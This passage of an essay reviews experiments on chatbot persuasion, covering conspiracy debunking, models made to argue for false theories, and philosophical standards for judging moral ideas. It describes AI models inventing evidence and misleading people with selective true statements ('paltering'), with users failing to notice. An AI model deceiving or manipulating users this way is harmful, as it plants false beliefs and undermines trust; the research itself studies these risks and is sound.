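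*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect depends on who people think they are talking to. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Neither change made a detectable difference to how far people's confidence in their belief fell. It fell by about 10 points among people who had named a conspiracy theory, and by about 5 among those who had named some other belief that experts reject.

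The disguise only partly worked. At the end, 45 per cent of the "expert" group wrote about their partner as a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the "expert" group (48 per cent against 43), but the researchers got the same result when they counted the beliefs of everyone who left as unchanged. Every participant had a debunking conversation, so the researchers could compare the labels but couldn't tell how much of the 10-point fall would have happened without one.

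In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots do this "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", to quote the rest of the title. On this account, the arguments persuade people even though being known as an AI makes the chatbot less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues likewise mention a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive under a human expert's name. The three results disagree about whether the AI label reduces persuasion, but none of them suggests that people gave up their theories because they were in awe of a machine.

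Even so, the source may matter more than Boissin and colleagues conclude. In the *Science* study, people who had more trust in generative AI or in institutions changed their minds more. The experiment by Boissin and colleagues showed that an AI does as well as an expert, but an expert also has authority, and no group heard the same facts from someone they distrusted.

If an AI persuades people with facts, those facts need to be true. For the *Science* study, a professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from example conversations about 11 kinds of conspiracy theory, and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. This is a good record, but it covers only a handful of conversations out of thousands, and true claims can still give a one-sided picture. When Costello, Rabb and colleagues had a newer model discuss the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, the model's replies in 34 conversations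 included the false claim that he had not been murdered.

### Prejudice, elections and breaking news

The *Science* study included some theories that people hold without much conviction and others tied to whom they dislike or vote for. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory to a debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, or to one of two control conditions. The debunking conversation reduced belief substantially compared with the controls. People who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also became more favourable towards them. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a campaign group against antisemitism that supported the study, describes the reduction in belief as durable.

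This experiment comes closest of the debunking experiments to testing a change in moral views. The model argued about facts, and participants' feelings toward Jews also became warmer. But feelings can become warmer without a change in moral views. Someone can think better of Jews because they find a false accusation less convincing, and still hold the same view about how to treat people who really are guilty of something.

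In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI conversations could weaken the belief that fraud decided the 2020 American election. Across two experiments before the 2024 election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud. The AI tailored its replies either to the information behind a person's claim or to the person's values. Both approaches lowered belief compared with an unrelated conversation and with a plain statement that the claim was incorrect. The two did not differ significantly, so appealing to values added nothing noticeable to the facts, although it might well do so in a dispute that is about values to begin with. The firmest believers changed the most, but this may partly be because they had the most room to lower their belief and because regression to the mean affects extreme answers most.

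All these theories and the evidence against them had been around for years, and much of that evidence was in the text used to train models. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested what happens when there is hardly any evidence yet. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held a conspiracy theory about it, and another about a week after Kirk's killing in September 2025, with 1,042 people. The events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the researchers put a news summary in the instructions, marking which points were confirmed, debunked or still open.

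Debunking conversations lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with an unrelated conversation. Another group read a list of 15 fact-checked statements about the event. Debunking lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so the list lowered it by only about one point. Most people already had access to such facts, and seem to have needed a conversation that applied them to their own suspicions.

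Facts may not be the only reason these conversations lower belief. In the Trump conversations, the model used fewer facts and logical arguments than in conversations about older theories, but belief still fell. The gunman had left no manifesto and his motive was unknown. The model more often urged caution while little was known, asked people what evidence would change their minds, or told them to rely on credible sources. Such advice may persuade by itself, or people may easily give up a theory that is a few days old and has little evidence for it. The researchers didn't vary the model's tactics at random, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

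The follow-ups to these experiments tested for spillover rather than durability, because participants answered questions about later events and were not asked again about the original shooting. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. Participants who had had the debunking conversation had about half the control group's odds of thinking that the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden from most people. Only 58 per cent of the original believers took this survey, but the result held when the researchers gave extra weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones.

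After the Kirk experiment, there was a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and the debunking conversation had made no difference to conspiracy beliefs about this new event. A month later, belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower than in the control group, which was barely significant. With the extra weighting, the difference was 2.3 points and no longer significant. The estimate is close to the 2.5-point spillover in the *Science* study, so there may be a small real effect that an experiment of this size can't reliably detect. Quoting the Trump follow-up without this one would be a mistake.

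### Why a lasting belief need not be a true one

If a belief is still weaker two months after the conversation, a passing mood did not cause the change, and politeness probably didn't either. Psychologists have found that people who change their minds by weighing arguments tend to keep their new views, while the effect of a confident voice or an emotional image wears off sooner. Costello and colleagues therefore take the persistence as a sign that participants considered the evidence. This is plausible, though people can also keep a conclusion long after they have forgotten the reasons for it.

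The persistence of a new belief doesn't show that it is true. The beliefs that the chatbot removed had been durable too, and some theories about the Kennedy assassination have lasted for decades. We think the participants ended up better informed because historians, engineers and courts have examined the claims, and we would think so even if the effect had worn off within days. An AI's ability to change a belief doesn't show that the new belief is right either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the study in which a model argued on either side, the model could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

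The debunking experiments can't separate these possibilities, because the model nearly always argued for the side that the evidence supports. In the equation shift = a + bS + cF, S was almost always 1. A fall of 17 points could be due mostly to b, the added effect of arguing for the correct side, or entirely to a, the effect of a tireless and well-read opponent whichever side it argues.

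## Testing whether true claims persuade better than false ones

The truth advantage, b, is how much more a chatbot persuades people when it argues for the true side than when it argues for the false one. To measure it, researchers have to make the same chatbot argue both sides. Before anyone ran this experiment with chatbots, some writers had given reasons to expect a truth advantage and others had given reasons to doubt it.

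### Why truth might have an edge

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argued that true claims have an advantage in debate. He was answering two writers who thought facts alone had failed to persuade voters and recommended stories and emotional appeals. Alexander pointed out that a health institute can make a touching documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both sides hire good film-makers, the right side wins only by luck. He expects debate to be different because the side that is right has better evidence to present.

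This applies only to debates in which both people want to take part, respect each other and are open to changing their minds, with no audience to impress and some way to look up simple facts. A conversation with a chatbot has no audience, and the user can usually look things up. But a chatbot instructed to defend one side won't change its position, and nothing makes the user check its claims. Alexander also calls truth "a weak signal" that becomes clear only gradually, so an experiment counts against him only if it is precise enough to rule out a small advantage for true claims.

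In a 2019 reply on LessWrong, Davis Kingsley warned that a weapon can also favour the wrong side. Shouting favours loud people and television advertising favours rich ones, and each side will try to move a dispute to where it has the advantage. A fast, detailed written conversation might favour whoever can produce the largest number of plausible details, and a speaker who is free to invent them never runs out.

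Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and the author of *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), thinks people are much harder to fool than this suggests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that communication lasts only if listeners benefit from it on average, because listeners who were regularly harmed by what they heard would evolve to stop listening. Humans rely on one another's information far more than other apes do, so they must have ways of checking it, which Mercier calls "open vigilance". In experiments with a logic puzzle that most people get wrong, people change their minds quite easily when given a good argument for the right answer. Mercier thinks people more often reject good information than accept bad information. He isn't worried about persuasive AI, partly because reliable sources can use it too, though he said he knew little about language models.

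The philosopher Joseph Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably tracks the truth. In *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, he points out that people form an opinion of a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing a face for a tenth of a second, which shows that they are checking something, though not necessarily well. In decades of lie-detection experiments, average accuracy has rarely exceeded 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50. In Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book, the reviewer also agrees that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

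Mercier and Shieber rely on evidence from very different situations. A logic puzzle has an answer that anyone can verify after seeing the argument, while a lie detection experiment gives people little to judge by except the speaker's manner. A chatbot conversation about the Kennedy assassination is somewhere in between, because the listener can follow the reasoning but can't check the facts behind it during the conversation.

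### The same chatbot on both sides

The most direct evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which Costello and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. To take part, people had to rate the theory between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for the theory (which they call "bunking") or against it. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Participants rated the theory again after the conversation, which typically lasted five to ten minutes.

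Costello and colleagues released the first version of the study in January 2026, with three experiments and 2,724 people. The current version, from July, has four experiments and 3,996 people. The first experiment used a variant of GPT-4o without safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o, and the third added an instruction to argue only with accurate claims. The fourth compared four leading models of the time, with their usual safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to make up evidence, whichever side it argued.

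| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

(The fourth of the newer models, GPT-5.2, mostly would not argue for the theories, so its results aren't comparable.)

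In the first two experiments, arguing for the truth gave no detectable advantage in persuasion. A rough pooling of the two gives a truth advantage of −0.3 points, with a margin of error from about −2 to +1.5. Alexander's weak signal could still exist, since a one-point advantage falls within that margin. Among the three newer models in the table, some persuaded better with the truth and others with falsehoods, and the average advantage is close to zero. These results are discouraging for anyone who expected people to see through a lying chatbot. The standard model was also about as willing to argue for a conspiracy theory as the one without safeguards, and made a real attempt in 97 per cent of conversations.

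Costello and colleagues left out a control group because, in earlier studies, chatting with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed people's beliefs. The omission matters slightly more here than in a study of debunking alone. If belief in these theories would have fallen by one point without any argument, the experiment understates the rise by one point and overstates the fall by one, so the estimated truth advantage is two points too high.

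A bigger difficulty is that conspiracy theories differ from the official accounts in how surprising they are, as well as in truth. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the participants' theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so they are reasonable stand-ins for falsehoods. But they are also more surprising. On a ten-point scale, participants in the first experiment rated the chatbot 6.2 for telling them things they hadn't heard before when it argued for the theory, and 5.1 when it argued against. If truth and surprise have separate, additive effects, the shift produced by the true side minus the shift produced by the conspiracy side equals the effect of truth minus the effect of surprise. A difference of zero could mean that neither truth nor surprise persuades people, or that both do equally. On a moral question where the sound view is also the surprising one, both effects would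 favour that view.

Large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of them moved 40 points or more towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The fourth experiment showed a similar pattern. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth might have an advantage in producing the largest changes of mind. Some of the difference may come from the limits of the 100-point scale, though. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably started above 60, too high to rise by 40 points, than below 40, too low to fall by 40.

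Participants did not seem to notice when they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and the chatbot that argued for them as more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to that chatbot. They rated the two chatbots as about equally biased. Perhaps people like to be agreed with, since everyone had chosen a theory they found partly credible. The second experiment gave similar ratings, but in an analysis pooling all four experiments, ratings were higher for the debunking chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. At the least, a company could not rely on user ratings to reveal that its chatbot was dishonest.

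### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, the chatbot was instructed to use accurate and truthful arguments on both sides. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 23 per cent of the standard model's claims for the theories as false, compared with 6 per cent when the model had this instruction.

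Part of the change came from the model switching sides. In 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Without them, the average rise would have been about 8 points. The instruction therefore reduced the average rise by roughly four points through weaker arguments and another three through changes of side.

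Costello and colleagues also limited the comparison to conversations in which the model would have argued for either side. The truth advantage there was 3.1 points, with a range from 0.1 to 6.1. They did not preregister this experiment separately and treat its results as exploratory. Still, preventing the chatbot from lying gave truth some advantage, which listeners' vigilance had not measurably done in the first two experiments, when the chatbot could lie.

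Even with the instruction, the chatbot raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It did this partly by paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, the CIA did once run secret mind-control experiments, and the trails behind aircraft can last for hours. A chatbot that mentions both facts but leaves out that the trails are frozen water can argue for "chemtrails" without lying. In the quarter of promotional conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

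Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is hard to police because checking each claim separately turns up no errors. It may be even harder in moral arguments. Someone defending battery farms could truthfully mention that the hens are vaccinated and safe from foxes. Much of the disagreement about such farms is about which facts deserve attention and how much weight to give them, and an instruction to state only true facts doesn't settle either question.

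### A model that argued the other way

Among the newer models, the share of false claims differed widely by developer. When the models were told to promote a theory, 41 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's supporting claims were false, compared with 82 per cent for Grok 4 and 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet Claude raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model with a higher share of false claims was not necessarily more persuasive.

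When GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, by contrast, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and explicitly declined in another 16 per cent. Costello and colleagues describe this as an almost complete refusal, although the model did try to promote the theory in about one conversation in five. Fewer than 4 per cent of its claims were false. The people it was supposed to persuade ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

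Calling this a truth advantage would be misleading if the term means that people receive true claims better, because GPT-5.2's users rarely heard the false side argued well. An equally capable model with different training could have promoted the theories, as the other three did. For factual claims, a developer can at least consult evidence when deciding what its model should refuse to argue.

### Correcting the lies

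The researchers could not ethically leave people with false beliefs, so they gave a correction to everyone who had heard the case for a theory. These participants first read that the AI might have used false information. A new copy of GPT-4o, given the whole earlier conversation, then rebutted the false claims in it. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

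In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second, they ended 3.2 points below their starting point. The fourth experiment added a correction for people who had heard the case against their theory, and the effect of that conversation persisted after the correction. This is some evidence for Alexander's position, because honest scrutiny undid the false beliefs but not the true ones.

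But the correction was tested under unusually favourable conditions. It came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had just heard, and opened with an admission that the first chatbot might have lied. Outside an experiment, someone who has been misled may never hear a correction, or may hear it from a source they dislike. No group first heard the case against a theory and then heard a second, dishonest chatbot argue for it, so we don't know whether the better-informed belief would have survived.

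No one asked participants about their beliefs weeks later, either. If people forget invented evidence more easily, or are more likely to see it contradicted, true claims might prove more persuasive only over time. The effects in the earlier debunking research lasted two months, but that result covers only arguments for the true side, so it doesn't show whether the effects of false claims fade faster.

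### What people would post

An idea spreads further if the people who adopt it also pass it on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Five AI models judged which side each post took.

True claims did have an advantage in what participants were willing to share. After conversations against a theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22 points. After conversations in favour, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and showed no clear change with Gemini. It fell by 21 points with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when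 told to support it. In conversations where the model argued as instructed, debunking a theory changed what people would post about three times as much as promoting it did.

Differences in belief don't explain this gap, since the chatbots had moved private belief by similar amounts in both directions. The gap was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

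The model of spreading ideas from the first section can include this. Let v_A be the probability that a holder of idea A speaks up when meeting someone who disagrees, and v_B the same for idea B. Then

p′ = p + p(1 − p)(v_A s_A − v_B s_B)

Suppose A and B are equally persuasive, with s_A and s_B both 0.05, but holders of A speak up 60 per cent of the time and holders of B 40 per cent. Starting from one person in a hundred, A reaches half the population after about 460 rounds. If both groups spoke up equally often, A would stay at one in a hundred.

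So a truth advantage in sharing could matter even if there is none in private persuasion. The posts were hypothetical, although research has found that what people say they would share is a fair guide to what they actually share. A more serious doubt is that people may share true claims more readily because those claims are respectable, rather than because they are true. Posting that the moon landing was faked can be embarrassing because most people think it false. Someone in 1950 who had privately come to accept homosexuality would also have had good reason to keep quiet. If fear for one's reputation explains the result, it would favor common moral opinions over uncommon ones, regardless of which were sound.

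### A quiz with known answers

The surprise, distrust and glamour that come with conspiracy theories matter little in a quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten questions with two possible answers each, drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

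People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5.

Claude corrected about 41 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22 per cent of those that would have been right, so by that measure truth was nearly twice as effective as lies. Lies changed overall accuracy slightly more, but as Liu and colleagues point out, 70.2 per cent of answers would have been right anyway, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

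That comparison isn't fair either, because some of the people who were right knew the answer rather than guessing it. If 40 per cent knew it and would never change their minds, and half of the other 60 per cent guessed correctly, accuracy would also be about 70 per cent. Claude would then have corrected 41 per cent of the unlucky guessers and misled 50 per cent of the lucky ones, so lies would again have been more persuasive. Whether true or false claims were more persuasive depends on how many people were open to persuasion, which the quiz didn't measure. Liu and colleagues recommend harder questions, which people would get right about half the time.

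Some of Claude's persuasiveness had little to do with evidence on either side. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than the human persuaders, and these words statistically accounted for part of its lead over them. The analysis was exploratory and only counted words, so the words may reflect something else in Claude's style. Still, a confident manner adds to *a* in the equation, because a chatbot can use it for any answer.

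*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a more direct test of the truth advantage. Participants who received only a hint were as likely to move from a true claim to a false one as the other way round, but true claims did better when participants had a conversation. This fits Alexander's view that discussion helps truth in a way that mere assertion doesn't. However, in a further experiment that compared human persuaders with language models, the truth advantage was significant only for the humans.

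The humans were least successful when they argued for something they knew to be false, so they may have done worse with false claims because they were bad at lying. If so, some of the truth advantage in ordinary conversation comes from people's discomfort with deceit, and that part of the advantage disappears when a language model argues fluently for either side. The researchers warn that the advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

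The quiz gives one reason to be more hopeful about what happens as people spend more time with an AI persuader. Over the ten questions, people became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to follow it to right answers did not reliably change. The same pattern appeared with DeepSeek but not with human persuaders. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80 per cent confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60 per cent of the time afterwards, down from 73 per cent.

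Mercier would predict roughly this, but it works only for people who already know some of the answers. A chatbot that was truthful on nine subjects and dishonest on the tenth might never give them a reason to doubt it. On moral questions, users can compare a chatbot's claims only with their own moral views, so a user whose views are mistaken will trust the chatbot less when it is right.

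## Choosing a standard for a correct moral idea

A fact-checker can look up whether a chatbot told the truth about the moon landing, but not whether it is wrong to eat a factory-farmed chicken. To mark one side of a moral debate as correct (S = 1 in the equation shift = a + bS + cF), a researcher first needs a standard of correctness, and philosophers disagree about what "correct" means for moral ideas.

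### What "correct" could mean

Moral realists think that moral claims report facts, and that some of them get the facts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel ought to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. For a realist, both are true or false in the same way, so a moral question has a right answer even if everybody gets it wrong. A researcher who adopts this standard has no direct way to check whether a moral view meets it. She can only collect indirect evidence, such as whether the people who hold the view knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and reached it independently of one another.

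Constructivists believe that moral facts depend on what rational people would agree to under suitable conditions, so a moral claim is correct because a good procedure would lead to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes several such procedures. In Thomas Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. A researcher could roughly approximate this by giving people the facts, removing any pressure and seeing what they agree on. But real people fall short of the ideal ones, and chickens can't take part, so someone has to decide beforehand whether anyone may object on their behalf.

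Expressivists think that "eating meat is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe anything. This seems to leave nothing to be mistaken about. Simon Blackburn answers that people can still worry that their view wouldn't survive if they became better informed, more imaginative, more mature or more coherent. *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester, 2022) develops this idea into a theory of correctness. The theory suits experimenters because they can give people better information and see which views change.

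Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that Blackburn's account fails for a view that would survive every improvement and still be wrong. If my own view is stable in this way, I can't make sense of its being mistaken, though I can think that your equally stable view is mistaken. Gamester replies that when reasonable people disagree at the most basic level, it may be indeterminate who is correct. A researcher who accepted this would have to leave S blank for some debates.

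All three camps want moral views to rest on accurate information and careful thought, but they disagree about whether this makes a view correct or is only a sign that it might be.

### One argument and six standards

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that she should stop eating factory-farmed meat because pigs and chickens on factory farms suffer badly, she could eat well without it, and it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a small benefit. Researchers could apply several stand-ins for correctness to this argument.

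The accuracy of the factual premises is the easiest standard to apply. A fact-checker can investigate how pigs live and what the user could eat instead, and people on both sides of the debate accept that false claims are a fault. Kumar and Campbell's theory of moral progress also starts from accurate beliefs. According to *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, these are beliefs about what other individuals are like and how they are being treated. The treatment of animals on factory farms is one of their examples.

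The chatbot's argument meets this standard if it contains no exaggeration. But so does a careful argument for the other side, such as one based on the facts that meat is a cheap source of protein and that many people's jobs depend on it. A fact-checker can't score the premise about severe suffering and small benefits, because it isn't a factual claim.

A stricter standard requires the new view to survive the best opposing case. After the conversation, a second, equally capable chatbot could argue to the user that these animals would never have lived without farming, or that one shopper's choices don't affect how many pigs a farm raises. A major advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide in advance who is right. In the conspiracy experiments, a correction undid the false beliefs while the better-informed ones persisted, so the method can work where the answer is known.

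On a moral question, though, a user's view may survive only because she is stubborn, or because her side has the argument advantage, which predicts what will spread whether or not it is right. The result also depends on which opposing case is chosen as the "best." A user who keeps her view after hearing that pigs would otherwise not exist might have dropped it after a good argument about what poor families can afford.

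A user can test a moral idea for consistency, without a second chatbot, by comparing the case with another that she regards as alike in every way that matters. For example, she might be horrified to see a dog in a crate too small to turn around in. If she can't name a relevant difference between the dog and a breeding pig, she has a reason to object to the pig's crate too, and she would have to explain why she still buys the pork. The chatbot's argument does well by this standard.

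But she could also restore consistency by deciding that crates are fine for dogs. Logic doesn't determine which judgement she should give up. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to make people suffer as much as possible. He would pass any test of consistency. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people, while Kantian constructivists think that proper reasoning would rule this out.

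Endorsement after reflection combines several of these tests. In the method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person starts with her considered judgements, those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she can revise either. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and findings from fields such as psychology and economics. She reaches equilibrium when all of these fit together.

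The user might think that it is wrong to kick a dog but fine to eat bacon. The principle that it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a small benefit explains the first judgement and conflicts with the second. She could give up bacon, or she could add an exception for food and check whether she accepts everything else it allows, such as force-feeding geese. If she loves bacon, she has a stake in the answer, so her judgement about it may not count as a considered one. The same may be true of a campaigner whose friends are all vegan.

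A researcher could approximate this by giving people some weeks to read and think, then asking whether they still accept the view and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the full method impossibly demanding, although a partial version can improve on unexamined opinion. Two people may also reach different equilibria. Scanlon recommends that they go back over their reasoning to see where they diverged and whether either would now take back a step. If neither would, he thinks both views may be equally justified, in which case the method would not give a researcher the single value needed for S.

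Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on the path her reflection takes. Rawls acknowledged this, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of the method reply that a person can learn about such effects and allow for them. This is harder when a chatbot chooses which case she considers first. She may give up bacon if it opens with the dog in the crate but keep eating it if it opens with a struggling farmer, and she may sincerely endorse either result.

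Agreement among people who start from different beliefs offers some protection against the quirks of one person's reasoning. Rawls later hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles for different reasons. A utilitarian might oppose factory farms because of the suffering, a Christian because people should be good stewards of creation, and a farmer because he thinks they are bad husbandry. If their starting points really are different, they are less likely to have made the same mistake, though they may still share a bias, for instance because most of them probably grew up eating meat.

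Professors don't yet agree on whether eating meat is wrong. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* describes a survey that asked whether it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals. The sample comprised 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 other professors, according to *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). Almost 60 per cent of ethicists thought it was wrong, compared with just under 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19.6 per cent of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in what they ate. Studying ethics may lead people to condemn eating meat, or people who already condemn it may be drawn to ethics. A narrower claim about factory farms might also attract wider agreement than one about all meat from mammals.

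The remaining option is to use hindsight. Nearly everyone now agrees that abolishing slavery was right, so a researcher could check whether a proposed standard would have supported abolition in 1780. Agreement among the powerful would clearly have picked the wrong side, but consistency might have picked the right one, because defenders of slavery had to explain why liberty mattered for one person and not for another.

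Abolition is less useful for learning which arguments lead to the truth. One explanation attributes British abolitionists' success to their appeals to national honour, but *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* points out that much public moral speech may come from people joining a cause that is already winning for other reasons. Hindsight is also partly circular, because people who judge past debates by the views that won will seldom find that the wrong side won.

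We can't yet judge the argument about meat with hindsight. Opponents of factory farming often compare themselves to the abolitionists, who also faced a profitable industry. But the campaigners for Prohibition in America faced one too, and they often spoke of harm to innocent people. Few people now think they were right to ban alcohol.

The choice of standard can change an experiment's result even when the data stay the same. Suppose a chatbot moves people 9 points when it argues that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and 6 points when it argues that it is acceptable, and that both sides are equally appealing. The bonus for soundness is the correct side's effect minus the incorrect side's. It is 3 points if the researcher goes by consistency and concludes that eating this meat is wrong, or if she goes by the majority of ethicists. It is −3 points if she goes by the majority of professors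 outside philosophy. If she relies on accurate premises alone, both sides pass and she can't calculate the bonus.

### Taking a chatbot's word for it

Two users might finish a conversation with a chatbot equally sure that factory farming is wrong, although one can explain why and the other is taking the chatbot's word for it. Philosophers were debating whether this difference matters long before chatbots existed. Alison Hills gave a much-discussed example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

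This is moral deference, and many people find it odd, even though nobody would mind if Eleanor took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer. Hills thinks that what Eleanor lacks is moral understanding. As Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes it, someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can:

- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong, and explain it in her own words;
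- work out that it is wrong from the reasons, and give the right reasons when told that it is wrong;
- do both of these for similar cases that nobody has discussed with her.

These abilities let her make good judgements when her friend isn't there. Hills thinks the abilities also affect how much credit her actions deserve. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to has done the right thing, but he hasn't responded to the reasons that make it right.

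Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on others' moral judgement all the time and are often wise to. A couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents to pay more, and they ask a friend because they know their own interests may bias them. Thinking about it further might only help them talk themselves out of good advice. Sliwa argues that Eleanor's case seems odd because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, not because she relies on someone else's judgement. If she had asked another equally sensible friend, she might have come away believing the opposite. Trusting one art expert about a disputed Monet would be unwise for the same reason.

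Hills doubts that disagreement is the whole explanation. Disagreement should make Eleanor as suspicious of her own judgement as of her friend's, yet people still feel that she ought to think the question through herself. However, Hills accepts that some people judge so badly that they would do better to follow advice. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, argues against her that knowledge without understanding may be less than ideal without being bad, and that this gives nobody a reason to ignore reliable advice.

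Sliwa's objection becomes more serious if Eleanor asks a chatbot, because the answer may depend on what the operator wrote in the system prompt, which she has no way of knowing. Someone who defers can adopt an unsound idea as easily as a sound one, and will probably switch again if the chatbot's answer changes, whereas someone who understands the reasons has some way to notice that the advice has got worse. This matters because experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) suggest that people do defer to AI moral advice to some extent.

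A chatbot can also explain its claims, which Eleanor's friend didn't do. *Moral Testimony* treats understanding as something like a skill, which people usually can't acquire just by being told. But *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide understanding when speaker and listener cooperate, and a user who keeps asking "why?" is cooperating in a similar way.

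A researcher could use Hills's list to check whether people understood a moral idea or merely deferred. After a conversation about pigs, the researcher could ask them to judge the case of farmed salmon and give their reasons. Those who deferred should struggle. This test wouldn't capture everything, since Sliwa later argued in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that the list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A person who has worked in a slaughterhouse may understand something about killing animals that she can't put into words. A good score also wouldn't prove the conclusion right, because people can give fluent, consistent reasons for a mistaken view.

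### Whose morality is in the standard?

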